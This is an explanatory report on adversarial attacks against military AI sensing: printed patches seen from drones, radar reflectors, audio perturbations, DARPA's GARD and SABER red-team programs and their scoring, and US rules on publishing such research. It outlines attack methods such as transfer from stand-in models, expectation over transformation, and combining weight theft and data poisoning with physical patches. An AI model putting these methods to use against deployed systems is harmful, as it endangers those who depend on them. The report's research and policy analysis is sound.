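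On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, following an order from President Trump to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the government. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that existing programs will continue without interruption. But Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reports that the office's new website names only its head and principal deputy. Pentagon spokespersons would not describe its current structure, and an anonymous source said that several senior posts were vacant. JATIC belonged to the office's Assessment and Assurance Division, and outsiders can no longer easily check who runs it.

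### People, companies and published papers

Methods also move with the people who know them. Jason Martin, a co-author of the Intel study, worked on it at Intel under DARPA funding. By the time it appeared, he had moved to HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems. Martin had earlier helped to write ShapeShifter, a physical attack on the same type of object detector. HiddenLayer thus gained someone with years of practice in such attacks, some of it funded by DARPA. One case doesn't show how often this happens, and papers usually list only an author's current employer.

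Young companies can bring civilian software practice into defense through contracts. OpenTeams, a private company that works on open-source software, built Checkmaite for JATIC. The application combines the program's separate tools, so a tester can check an image classifier or an object detector without learning each one. According to *CDAO JATIC*, a page by Kitware, another company in the program, military programs had been writing their own test tools, with little assurance that the tools would work together. OpenTeams has since widened Checkmaite's purpose beyond JATIC.

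Military programs can use published methods without a contract with the researchers who developed them. GARD is the best example, since DARPA required its testbed team to collect attacks from the literature. Joshi and colleagues ran the fast gradient sign method in a DARPA evaluation without needing the agreement of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who had listed no sponsor for it. Engineers in any other country can use GARD's results in the same way.

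### Civilian test methods in German defense

fortiss, a software research institute in Munich, wants to move methods from civilian industry into German defense. Its white paper, by Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, starts from a mismatch in timing. Armies buy vehicles and aircraft to last for decades, but the software and AI models inside them may need to change within days. Each update or retraining can alter how the system behaves, so testers need a quick way to produce new evidence that it is safe and effective.

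For this, the institute proposes search-based testing, a method engineers have used on automated driving. Its free program, OpenSBT, searches for dangerous traffic situations in a simulator. The program runs many versions of a scene, scores each by how close the car comes to a collision, and uses the scores to choose which versions to try next. Unlike a gradient attack, the search needs only these scores, not the model's weights. Researchers worked with the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO to try the method on automatic emergency braking in two simulators, one of them CARLA.

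Sofia and colleagues argue that engineers could keep the same search and change the score. The program could then look for the jamming or false navigation signals that push a drone furthest off course, or for the conditions in which a target-identification model makes the most mistakes. For civilian uses, they rate the method at 5 to 6 on the nine-step technology readiness scale, which means that engineers have tried it in realistic conditions but have not yet put it into service. Nobody at fortiss has yet validated it against jamming, deliberately false signals or blocked sensors, which are conditions that matter in war.

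The German white paper cites GARD's public web page as evidence that military AI needs this kind of testing. GARD, however, had a budget, a government evaluator and eventually an office to take over its tools. The white paper is a proposal by an institute that offers itself as a technical partner, which is a reason for caution about its claim that the search method is "directly transferable". Another reason is that, in the Intel study, the result of an attack in CARLA depended heavily on how the attacker dealt with the simulator's distortions. A search in simulation could go wrong in a similar way when engineers apply its findings to a real drone.

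Sofia and colleagues discuss the gap between simulation and reality, and recommend comparing simulated failures with physical tests. For 2026 and 2027, they ask researchers to run small transfer studies using the existing search method with new scores. For 2027 to 2029, they want an independently hosted open benchmark of the failures found, which certification authorities could cite. Trials with military operators under realistic conditions would follow in 2029 and 2030.

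## Why laboratory attacks may fail against fielded systems

In most published experiments, the researchers have the target model's weights and feed altered files straight into it. A soldier trying to fool an enemy drone usually has neither the weights nor direct access to the model's input. In its call for proposals for SABER, DARPA warns that laboratory results may mislead the Defense Department about how well the attacks would work in the field. It treats those results as an upper limit and calls it an open question whether real attacks would reach that limit.

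To use a published attack against a fielded system, an army needs to learn something about the target model or find a similar enough model to stand in for it. It also needs a way to deliver the attack, such as a printed pattern, a radio signal or a break-in to the computers that store training data. The attack then has to work despite changes in distance, viewing angle, light and weather, and despite the processing that a camera or radar applies before the model receives an image.

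### Attacks built on a stand-in model

Without the target's weights, an attacker has to develop the attack on a stand-in model and rely on it also working on the target. Later researchers added to Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why attacks transfer. According to the review of this work in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025), one further reason is that different models come to depend on the same fragile patterns in their training data.

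RAND, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the US military, measured how much each piece of knowledge about a target model helps an attacker. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues trained a small network that sorted tiny color photographs into ten classes with 73% accuracy. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, using stand-in models when the attacker did not know the weights.

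| What the attacker knew | Network's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Even the attacker who knew least left the network with 18% accuracy, not much better than the roughly 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. When Zhang and colleagues blurred this attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, the network's accuracy rose only to 20%.

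Those figures probably overstate how well attacks would work in the field. Every stand-in model sorted pictures into the same ten classes, and the researchers cautioned that results would vary from case to case. An army facing an unfamiliar drone may not know which objects the drone's model recognizes or how its camera processes an image. In GARD's speaker-recognition test, an attack built on a model very different from the target had no effect.

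How well an attack transfers between two models can also depend on which one it was built against. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tested decals on two models that mark which pixels of an aerial image belong to a vehicle and that share part of their design. A decal built against the first model beat a plain decal of the same size by 15.2 percentage points on that model but by only 3.2 points on the second. A decal built against the second model, which was harder to fool, beat the plain decal by about the same margin on both, at 5.6 and 6.0 points.

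Zhang and colleagues advised the Defense Department to protect weights and training data first, partly because their other defenses worked badly. One defense was to train several models on separate shares of the data and switch to a spare if an enemy stole the first. Three models, each trained on a third of the data, were right only 10% to 12% of the time under attack, compared with 18% for the single model under the same attack. Scrambling the pixels before they reached the network weakened the attacks but reduced the network's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

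An enemy can also steal the missing knowledge. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks if the attacker has network access.

### Preparing a pattern for many views

An adversarial example that works on one photograph often stops working when the camera moves, because the attacker computed the change for one exact set of pixels. The usual remedy is a method called expectation over transformation, which optimizes the pattern for many views at once. Let d be the pattern, and let t be one set of viewing conditions, such as a certain size, angle and brightness. Let t(x, d) be the picture that a camera would take of the scene x with the pattern in it. Then:

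*choose the pattern d that maximizes the average of L(t(x, d), y) over many conditions t*

At each step, the program picks conditions at random, simulates how the pattern would look under them and adjusts the pattern to raise the loss. The resulting pattern is usually weaker in any single view but works in more views similar to the simulated ones.

Shrestha and colleagues measured how much weaker a decal is when it must work on many images instead of one. They simulated aerial images of vehicles with a square decal, two meters wide, on the roof. For 24 of these images, they compared decals fitted to one image each with a single decal that had to work for every vehicle, height and position. All the decals used only printable colors. The fitted decals succeeded on all 24 images, and the general one on 10. A picture of a defeated detector is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work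 in the field if the researchers built the pattern for that one picture.

Distance causes a more basic problem, because a camera blends fine detail together. The pattern on the decal was 256 cells wide, and one pixel of the camera image covered 5.6 cm of the scene. Along one side of a pixel, the number of cells was therefore:

*256 × 0.056 m / 2.0 m ≈ 7.2*

Each pixel averaged about 50 cells (7.2 × 7.2). With the same lens at twice the distance, it would average about 200. The attacker would then need coarser markings or a larger surface, and the size of a vehicle's roof limits the surface.

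In the simulation, with the camera almost directly overhead, the general decal succeeded in 69% of cases at heights of 19 to 30 meters and in 4% at 50 to 63 meters. Across all heights, it succeeded 29% of the time when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical and never when the camera was beyond 60 degrees. Changing the light from morning to midday to evening had a smaller effect, with success rates between 11% and 17%.

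Printing was less of an obstacle than many researchers assume. One team printed and scanned a chart of 216 colors, then limited the optimizer to colors that their printer could reproduce. The resulting decal did better against three of six models that mark vehicle pixels, and worse against two of four detectors, than a decal made without that limit.

### Printed patches seen from the air

Simulations leave out much of what happens outdoors, and only a few teams have printed their patches and photographed them from above. In the main success, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues printed patterns for the roofs of cars and long strips to lay on the ground around them. They filmed three cars from a tenth floor, about 40 meters up, and from a drone at 60 meters. They then scored each frame with a widely used detector that they had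 retrained on aerial photographs of cars.

With a patch in place, the detector's average score for a car fell to between 20% and 75% of its usual level. Suppose a car normally scores 0.9 and the detector reports anything above 0.5. A drop to 75% would leave the score at about 0.68, and the detector would still report the car, but a drop to 20% would leave it at 0.18, and the detector would miss it.

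Tests on altered image files did not predict which design would work better outdoors. On the files, the strips around the car lowered scores by 81% and the roof patch lowered them by 71%. Outdoors, the roof patch worked better. For the gray car in sunlight, it lowered the usual score by 75%, compared with 57% for the strips. A roof patch moves with the car, while strips on the ground have to line up with it.

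Du and colleagues also had advantages that an army would often lack. They knew the detector's weights, and they optimized the patches on photographs of the same street and car park used in the tests, taken from the same heights.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, ran new tests on image files and also found the strips stronger there. But their table of outdoor results cites the 2021 study and matches it number for number, so both papers rely on the same field test.

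In both papers, patches optimized with simulated rain, fog and snow also lowered the detector's score less on average than patches optimized without them. Woo and Lee's table also reports average precision, and by that measure the weather-trained patches did more damage in all six comparisons. For the roof patch on ordinary images, they reduced the detector's average precision to 4.1%, compared with 6.0% for patches trained without weather. The value of simulated weather is therefore still unclear.

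RAND's researchers had far less success outdoors. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), by Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, describes a trial with a Jeep in the California desert. A drone filmed it in 22 sequences, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 meters). The team made its patches with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and first tested them on image files, where the larger patches reduced one detector's average precision from 45% to zero and another's from 71% to 2%.

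The researchers printed patches up to four feet square, fixed some to a Jeep and laid others along its route. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. Printing did not cause the failure, because close-up phone photographs of the printed patches still made the detector report many objects that were not there. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked.

Hartnett and colleagues suspected that their printed patch failed because of its scale. One of their detectors was trained on satellite images in which a patch 160 pixels wide covered 48 meters of ground, but the printed patch was only 1.2 meters wide, about 40 times smaller. Shrinking either the digital patch or the image around it to 89.5% of its original size was enough to defeat the attack.

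This failure is better evidence about RAND's patches than about patches in general. The team did not vary the size of most of its patches during optimization, while Du and colleagues varied size, rotation and brightness throughout and simulated the patch at roughly its printed size. RAND's computing resources were also modest. Hartnett and colleagues doubted that an attacker with more resources would find a patch that worked across a wide range of conditions, but they did not test this.

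An attack may also fail because its optimization went wrong. When Shrestha and colleagues first attacked one of their models, the patch did no better than a plain decal, and the model seemed immune. After they fixed the optimization by changing how the program computed and represented the patch, the same model proved vulnerable, although less so than a closely related model.

RAND's longer report describes a partial effect in the same kind of footage. At about 100 feet, a patch made the detector mark the Jeep as two objects instead of one, though a commander looking for the Jeep would still have found it. Above that height the effect vanished. The two accounts are compatible if the shorter paper did not count a badly drawn box as a success.

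In 2026, Shrestha and colleagues printed a decal designed to fool a detector, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each with and without it. In 21 of the pairs, the equivalent real-world height fell within the range they had simulated, and the decal fooled the detector in none of them. The sample is too small to show that the attack fails. Even if the true success rate were 13.3%, 21 straight failures would happen 5% of the time, and the simulated success rate for views from nearly overhead was lower, at 12.1%. The researchers estimate that a conclusive test would need about 100 pairs, and they ask readers not to treat this one as evidence about full-size vehicles.

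In *ARMOR* (2026), by contrast, a printed patch on the target was nearly as effective as the digital version. An undefended detector's confidence fell to 0.01, while that of a detector trained with the researchers' new defense stayed at 0.75 under the same attack. However, when the vehicles moved fast enough to blur, the defended detector did worse than the others on pictures without an attack. The researchers ran the blur test with palm-sized toy cars because driving real ones fast in a small area would have been dangerous.

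The detector's design and the attacker's skill seem to matter as much as whether the attack is digital or printed. Many studies also lack a control. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulations, the detectors missed 2.9% to 6.8% of vehicles carrying the optimized decal, but they also missed 1.1% to 4.9% of vehicles carrying a plain decal of the same size. Much of the apparent success came from covering part of the vehicle, regardless of the pattern.

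Almost none of this evidence concerns military equipment. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of ways to find poisoned images in military training data, calls for large military datasets with printed patches in realistic settings. Without them, it is unclear whether planting a backdoor in a military detector is a realistic threat.

### Radar and sound

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes that a moving aircraft collects along its path. It works at night and through vegetation, but its images are hard for people to read, so armed forces have a strong reason to automate their interpretation. A printed pattern does not affect these images, so an attacker has to change the radar echo, usually with metal reflectors.

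Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on radar images of ten kinds of military vehicle, which were taken from a public Air Force collection and pasted into larger scenes. Its average precision was 57%. When they simulated a small reflector, which shows up as a bright spot, on each vehicle, average precision fell to 32%. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, its average precision was 56%, so a defender could recover almost all of the lost precision with a software update. Reflectors would also attract attention, since analysts know that bright spots are often man-made objects.

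All of this work was done on a computer. According to *SAIPAS* (2025), another study of simulated reflectors, nobody had yet demonstrated an attack on radar recognition with real objects. Researchers often call such attacks "physical" because the simulations model the radar's physics, so a reader who takes the label literally could think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

For intercepted speech, Zhang and colleagues compared an adversarial attack with crude tampering. Their target system identified speakers in Mandarin recordings with 82% accuracy. The adversarial attack, which adds faint noise computed from a model's weights, reduced accuracy to 70%. Ordinary static reduced it to 56%, and slightly lowering the sampling rate, which listeners did not notice, reduced it to 32%.

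The comparison puts the adversarial attack at a disadvantage because it was designed to make software transcribe the wrong words, not to disguise a speaker. Used for its original purpose, it made software transcribe a recording of "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". However, the attack needs the model's weights and does not work reliably over the air. When the team sent altered and unaltered recordings over a radio link, both came through with too much static for the software to transcribe.

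Zhang and colleagues were more worried about attacks using sound than attacks using pictures. A newer audio attack that needed only queries to a model worked over the air 70% to 100% of the time, and transferred to other models 34% to 68% of the time. But researchers had usually tested such attacks in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

### Cheaper ways to hide a vehicle

RAND concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Defense Department than the academic literature implies. Zhang and colleagues argued that, although such attacks exist, an enemy would usually have a better option. For instance, someone who has broken into a military network far enough to alter images can do far more damage in other ways. An enemy could also use decoys like those in the Chinese exercise.

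If a patch hides a moving vehicle in 99% of frames, a detector running at 30 frames per second still finds the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, and software can join those sightings into a track. This assumes that the patch's failures are spread evenly over time. If the patch works from some angles and not from others, the vehicle could stay hidden for a minute and then be visible for the next, which would be more useful to the attacker.

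The report also relies on combining sensors, since a printed patch does not fool a radar. But the sensors have to be combined well. In 2018 an Uber test car with laser, radar and camera sensors killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded the record of her movements with each change. No attacker was involved, but one who could cause similar confusion would not need to defeat every sensor.

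RAND's scenario limits how widely its conclusion applies. In it, a defender searches for a high-value enemy asset with surveillance sensors that may be as far as 250 kilometers away. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch would need to be at least the size of a football field to be effective at such distances. A small drone or a ground vehicle gets much closer to what it observes. Zhang and colleagues also studied only hiding, and left decoys that cause false alarms for later work.

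### DARPA's SABER exercises

DARPA's SABER program is meant to settle such questions by experiment. In January 2026, DARPA stated on the program's web page that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI "in operational settings", and that the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The program will test two kinds of machine that armed forces might use within one to three years.

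DARPA divides the participants into three teams. Contractors supply the attack techniques, and one contractor combines them into a common toolkit. Other research groups already working for the government supply the vehicles and drones. A government team, which may include national laboratories and university research centers, plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. This team starts without passwords, model weights or sensors with hidden access installed in advance, so it has to gather its own information about each target.

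The contractors can combine four kinds of technique, which DARPA abbreviates as PACE:

- Physical methods change what a sensor sees, for example with high-quality printing that resists glare.
- Adversarial AI methods compute the changes that will mislead a model.
- Cyber methods break into the computers that store data or models.
- Electronic warfare methods send energy at sensors to corrupt what they record.

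Used in sequence, these techniques could fill the gaps in a published attack. Hackers might obtain a model's weights, and researchers could use them to compute a pattern to print. DARPA wants the toolkit to work even when its users know little about the target, and to use new information as they discover it.

The exercises allow manipulating a vehicle's steering by altering its sensor input or model weights, but not taking over the steering directly without touching the AI. Although DARPA asked bidders to justify their methods against the alternatives, exercises with this rule cannot fully answer RAND's question of whether ordinary jamming or hacking would be cheaper.

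In the first exercise, attackers try to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, attackers try to make small rotary-wing drones fail in reconnaissance or strike missions. The ground vehicles will probably carry laser and radar sensors, ordinary and thermal cameras, and satellite navigation. The drones will probably have only ordinary and thermal cameras. If RAND was right about combined sensors, attacks on the sensors' input should be harder in the first exercise.

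Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four week-long experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the government team uses only existing tools, to set a baseline. The contractors' new techniques are introduced in month three.

### How DARPA scores an attack

DARPA gives the attackers one score, the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric (ARTE):

*ARTE = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)*

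P is the share of normal performance the target keeps under attack. If a vehicle that normally averages 20 km/h slows to 18 km/h, P is 0.9. T is the time needed to prepare and deliver the attack, and C is its cost, both scaled from 0 to 1. The weights a, b and c set the importance of each, and DARPA can change them between exercises. A higher score is better for the attackers. DARPA expects the score to exceed the baseline by 10% in the third month, 20% in the sixth and 40% in the ninth.

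The table shows four imaginary attacks under two sets of weights. In the first set, damage, time and cost each have a weight of one third. In the second, damage has a weight of 0.8, and time and cost have 0.1 each.

| Attack | P | T | C | Score, equal weights | Score, damage weighted most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| Same damage, faster and cheaper | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
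| Much more damage, same time and cost | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.75 | 3.14 |
| No damage, almost free | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.73 | 1.23 |

With equal weights, the attackers can meet the 40% target by cutting their time and cost by roughly half, without doing any more harm to the vehicle. To reach the same score through damage alone, they would have to reduce the vehicle to 21% of its normal performance. An attack that has no effect scores best of the four if it is quick and cheap.

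The second set of weights removes most of the problem. The attack that is faster and uses fewer resources then scores only about 9% above the baseline, far from the target. The useless attack still scores slightly above the baseline.

DARPA says it designed the metric to encourage a range of solutions, and speed and cost matter in war. A patch that takes three weeks to prepare may be useless against a drone that receives a new model every few days. But if SABER meets its 40% target, readers will not know how vulnerable the vehicles were unless DARPA also publishes P and the weights.

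### Contracts and results so far

In February 2026 the defense companies Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems received SABER contracts worth $4.7 million and $3.9 million. A $4 million SABER contract for the software company Kitware became public in May. Kitware also works on JATIC, which gives test methods another path between DARPA's research and the Pentagon's own software.

DARPA's web page listed no results in January 2026, before any of these awards. The call for proposals allows four months of preparation, nine months for each exercise and two months to finish. If the program started in February, the ground exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027, so its final measurements would not yet have been taken in December 2026. The drone exercise would end in November 2027 and the program in January 2028. DARPA expected some of the work to be secret, so it may never publish the full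 results.

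## Rules on publishing defense-funded attack research

Before a defense-funded project begins, officials decide whether it counts as fundamental research, which largely settles whether its attacks will reach the public. The decision affects who may work on the project, how the team stores its files and whether it can publish without asking permission. DARPA treated GARD as fundamental research but not SABER, although the two programs draw on many of the same attacks.

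### The 1985 directive

The policy dates from the Cold War. In the early 1980s American officials feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting military technology from universities, and the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by the National Academy of Sciences. The academy concluded that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities and open science. President Reagan then signed the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually known as National Security Decision Directive 189.

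The directive defines fundamental research as basic or applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Those results should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency that needs to control them for national security must classify them. It must consider whether to classify them before making the award, and review the award periodically afterward. An agency therefore cannot forbid publication of unclassified fundamental research.

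The directive allows restrictions that other laws impose, such as export controls. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned of a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. The more important limit for attack research is that the directive protects only work that the sponsor agrees is fundamental.

A president could also withdraw the directive, since it is not a law. So far none has. In its guide to reviewing research proposals, the Department of War (2026) still uses the 1985 definition. (The Defense Department took this name in September 2025.)

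### From award to publication

The sponsor first decides whether a project is fundamental research. Under Pentagon memoranda from 2008 and 2010, officials should treat basic research, and applied research done on a university campus, as fundamental in nearly all cases. The exception is work that is very likely to reveal how well a military system performs, or to reveal a manufacturing technology that is unique and vital to defense.

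University grants usually come without publication limits. Defense contracts normally include a clause called *Disclosure of Information* (2016), from the Pentagon's contract rulebook, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). The clause forbids the performer to release any unclassified information about the contract or its program unless one of three conditions holds:

- The contracting officer, who acts for the government on the contract, has approved the release in writing.
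- The information was already public.
- The contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research.

The Department of Defense (2013) revised the clause to bring its treatment of fundamental research into line with the earlier guidance.

Unless someone makes the written determination, the team must therefore ask permission before it publishes a paper, gives a talk or posts code, even when nothing in it is secret. The request must describe the information, the medium and the purpose, and arrive at least ten business days before the planned release. The clause sets no deadline for the government's answer, so a team can lose its place at a conference because of a slow reply. A university subcontracted to a defense company must send its request through the company.

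Some results are neither secret nor free to release, and the government calls these controlled unclassified information. The current definitions for defense contracts come from the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, in force since February 2026. The type most relevant to attack research is technical information with a military or space application that is subject to release controls. Data sets and source code can count, whether the government supplied them or the funded researchers produced them. Under a restricted contract, a student's program for designing adversarial patches could become controlled while the student is still writing it. Information that anyone can lawfully obtain without restriction does not count, so the public version of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox stays uncontrolled even when a military team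 uses it.

Under the disclosure clause, fundamental research cannot involve controlled information of this kind. Suppose an Army office offers a university group drone images, marked as controlled, to test an adversarial patch on realistic data. If the group accepts the images under its contract, the project no longer qualifies as fundamental research, and the group needs approval to publish the results.

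Performers that handle controlled information must also protect the computers that hold it, report cyber incidents within 72 hours and, for some contracts, have a cybersecurity certification before they can win the work. Many more contractors would have needed an outside assessor from November 2026, but the Department of War (2026) suspended that stage in July. Program offices may still require contractors to assess themselves, and the underlying security standard still applies. The suspension makes controlled work cheaper for a small laboratory but does not loosen the limits on publishing it.

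The sponsor of a program that involves secrets writes a security classification guide, which lists the secret facts and the classification level of each. SABER's guide is controlled unclassified information. DARPA published its call for proposals on March 12, 2025, and bidders could request the guide until March 31 if they supplied evidence of their cybersecurity assessment. One bidder asked when secret work would begin, and DARPA told the bidder to request the guide. Outsiders therefore cannot check which findings about attacks DARPA considers secret.

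In pre-publication review, the last step before release, officials read the draft and can approve it, ask for changes or refuse. Technical documents from defense programs then carry a lettered distribution statement. Statement A approves a document for public release, while Statements B to F restrict it, for example to government agencies, defense contractors or people whom the responsible office approves. Statement A on a published paper indicates that an official cleared it, but readers cannot see what the reviewers removed.

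### GARD and SABER compared

GARD and SABER had different terms at almost every one of these steps.

| Term | GARD (2019 call) | SABER (2025 call and answers to bidders) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Fundamental research expected | Not fundamental research |
| Publication | No restrictions expected | DARPA's approval required |
| Attacks | Already published | Existing and new |
| Targets | Civilian models and data | Military ground vehicles and drones |
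| Secrecy | Military systems and data excluded | Unclassified, controlled and SECRET work |
| Type of award | Grants, cooperative agreements, contracts and other agreements | Contracts and other agreements, no grants |
| Foreign participants | Allowed if they comply with security and export laws | Excluded |

DARPA did not anticipate "publication restrictions of any kind" on fundamental research in GARD, and it required papers as one of the program's products. In the middle phase, teams working on theory had to write at least two papers with general results for the research community. DARPA's call for SABER requires performers to get permission before publishing "any information or results relative to the program".

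DARPA reserved the right to restrict GARD if the work was likely to disclose the performance of military systems, and it gave the same reason when it restricted SABER. The main difference was that GARD targeted civilian models and SABER targeted military machines. Two programs are too few to show that DARPA is becoming more secretive about attack research.

GARD also had a compromise common in defense research. A university working under a company could do fundamental research on its part of the project even if the company's own work was restricted. When a bidder asked whether SABER would allow the same, DARPA replied that any publication would need review and approval. DARPA expected that performers could probably do a good amount of the research between exercises in unclassified settings, but universities would still need permission to publish it.

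### Does secrecy follow the target or the method?

These terms suggest that, as a rule of thumb, a general method for fooling a model stays public and only its effect on a particular military system becomes secret. Much of the published research fits this rule. RAND could describe its failed desert trial in detail because the trial targeted research detectors rather than a fielded system. The Intel team published a stronger physical attack with GARD funding.

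Executive Order 13526, the current order on classification, limits classification to certain subjects, including weapons systems, military operations, and scientific matters relating to national security. An earlier version, Executive Order 12958, also covered these subjects. The current order forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security, and it applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Officials could not have used it to classify the fast gradient sign method, which Google's researchers developed without an outside sponsor.

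But officials can also classify methods. The list of subjects they can classify includes cryptology and intelligence methods, which both consist largely of techniques. When a bidder asked about attack techniques above the SECRET level, DARPA ruled them out for SABER but encouraged bidders to mention their experience with them. That answer makes sense only if some techniques are secret. DARPA also told bidders it wanted "generic" attacks that work against a variety of systems. Such an attack may disclose little about any one vehicle, but SABER's performers still need approval to publish it.

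The rule of thumb therefore describes fundamental research better than it describes a program like SABER. Suppose two groups independently invent the same way of making patches work at longer distances. One has a National Science Foundation grant and posts its paper at once. The other works under SABER and needs permission to publish. Once the first paper is out, the SABER group may discuss its contents because they are already public, but it still needs permission to say that the method worked on a SABER vehicle.

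The table shows how the publication rules would probably apply to five kinds of finding. SABER's classification guide is not public, so the last column is an inference from the public rules.

| Finding | In fundamental research | In SABER |
|---|---|---|
| New attack on a publicly available model | Publishable | Publishable if DARPA approves |
| Outdoor test against a research model | Publishable | Publishable if DARPA approves |
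| Source code for a general attack tool | Publishable | Possibly controlled |
| How much an attack slows a particular military vehicle | Outside fundamental research | Probably controlled or secret |
| Weights or training data of a fielded military model | Outside fundamental research | Probably controlled or secret |

Open research most lacks the findings in the last two rows. Reassuring results could stay secret too, because reporting that a vehicle resisted every patch in SABER's exercises would reveal how well a military system performs.

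### Clearances, citizenship and foreign students

SABER's lead contractors must be American organizations able to handle SECRET material. Each needs at least three key managers who are US citizens with SECRET clearances, plus enough cleared technical staff. The lead researcher should also be a US citizen with a clearance. Within 90 days of the award, the contractor must be able to get an approved computer system for secret work, and enough of its team's sites must have permission to store secret material.

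A person's part in SABER therefore depends on citizenship as well as skill.

| Person | Possible part in SABER |
|---|---|
| US citizen with a SECRET clearance | Research and exercises |
| US citizen without a clearance | Unclassified research, but not the exercises |
| Permanent resident | Research that is neither controlled nor secret |
| Student on a temporary visa | None |

DARPA told universities that foreign professors and students could take part only if they were "U.S. persons", a legal term that covers permanent residents as well as citizens. The university also needed a plan to keep non-citizens, including permanent residents, away from the secret parts. DARPA said that non-citizens could not work on the controlled parts either.

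These limits matter in machine learning because many of its students come from abroad. According to the National Science Foundation's annual count of new doctorates, students on temporary visas have for years earned more than half of those in computer science. In a research group that matched this pattern, more than half of the doctoral students could not work on SABER at all. The others could do unclassified research but would need clearances to attend the exercises. GARD's terms would have allowed all of them to take part, subject to security and export laws.

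Doctoral students also need publications, and a student whose thesis depended on SABER results would need DARPA's approval for it. Supervisors have good reason to avoid that risk. Some universities refuse such terms. Stanford's policy on openness, for example, generally bars projects that restrict publication or exclude people by citizenship. Other universities run separate research centers for restricted work. DARPA strongly discouraged these centers from bidding on SABER but listed them as possible members of the government team that carries out the attacks.

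No public figures appear to exist on how many researchers such terms exclude from work on attacks, or on how many universities decline them. All the publicly known SABER contracts went to companies. This is weak evidence that the terms affect universities, because universities may work as subcontractors without any public announcement. DARPA set no quotas for companies and universities and said it would judge proposals on quality alone.

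### Export controls and invention secrecy

Export controls can restrict attack research even when nothing in it is secret. The State Department controls weapons and related technical data, and the Commerce Department controls civilian technology with military uses. Under both sets of rules, a professor who shows controlled technical data to a student from another country, even inside an American laboratory, is treated as exporting it to that country.

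Most academic attack research falls outside these rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) describes federally funded research as open by general policy, with limits on secret work and some export-controlled information. Export controls generally don't cover published information or the results of fundamental research. But a university can lose this exemption if it gives a sponsor the right to approve its papers. Under DARPA's publication clause for SABER, a professor may therefore also have to check whether foreign students are allowed to see the unpublished results.

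The information still has to be on a control list, and ordinary adversarial examples fit the lists poorly. Since 2022 the Commerce Department has controlled certain tools for creating and delivering "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's protections to take data or run an attacker's instructions. An adversarial sticker on a road sign does neither, but SABER's break-ins to steal weights or corrupt training data come much closer to that definition. An attack designed for a particular weapon could also fall under the State Department's rules.

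The government can order researchers to keep an invention secret even if it did not fund their work. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows certain applications to defense agencies. If an agency finds that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. About 6,000 were in force in 2022, according to patent office figures obtained by the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that campaigns for less government secrecy.

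The orders probably matter little for most attack research, because they apply only to inventions in patent applications. Academics usually publish their attacks without seeking a patent, and mathematical methods are hard to patent. The orders are more likely to affect physical devices, such as the glare-resistant printing material that DARPA suggested for SABER's patches. Outsiders cannot tell whether any current order concerns an attack on machine learning, because the contents of the applications are secret.

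### New limits on partners in 2025 and 2026

Recent changes to American rules mostly restrict whom defense-funded scientists may work with, not what they may publish. According to the Association of American Universities, the defense act for fiscal 2025 required periodic checks of research awards. The act also barred Pentagon money for universities that do fundamental research with foreign institutions that the Pentagon lists as a risk.

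Pressure grew in September 2025, when the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on research with Chinese partners. According to its *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*, about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 involved Chinese organizations, and more than 700 of those involved organizations linked to China's defense industry and research. The count is not specific to machine learning, so it does not show how many of the papers concerned attacks.

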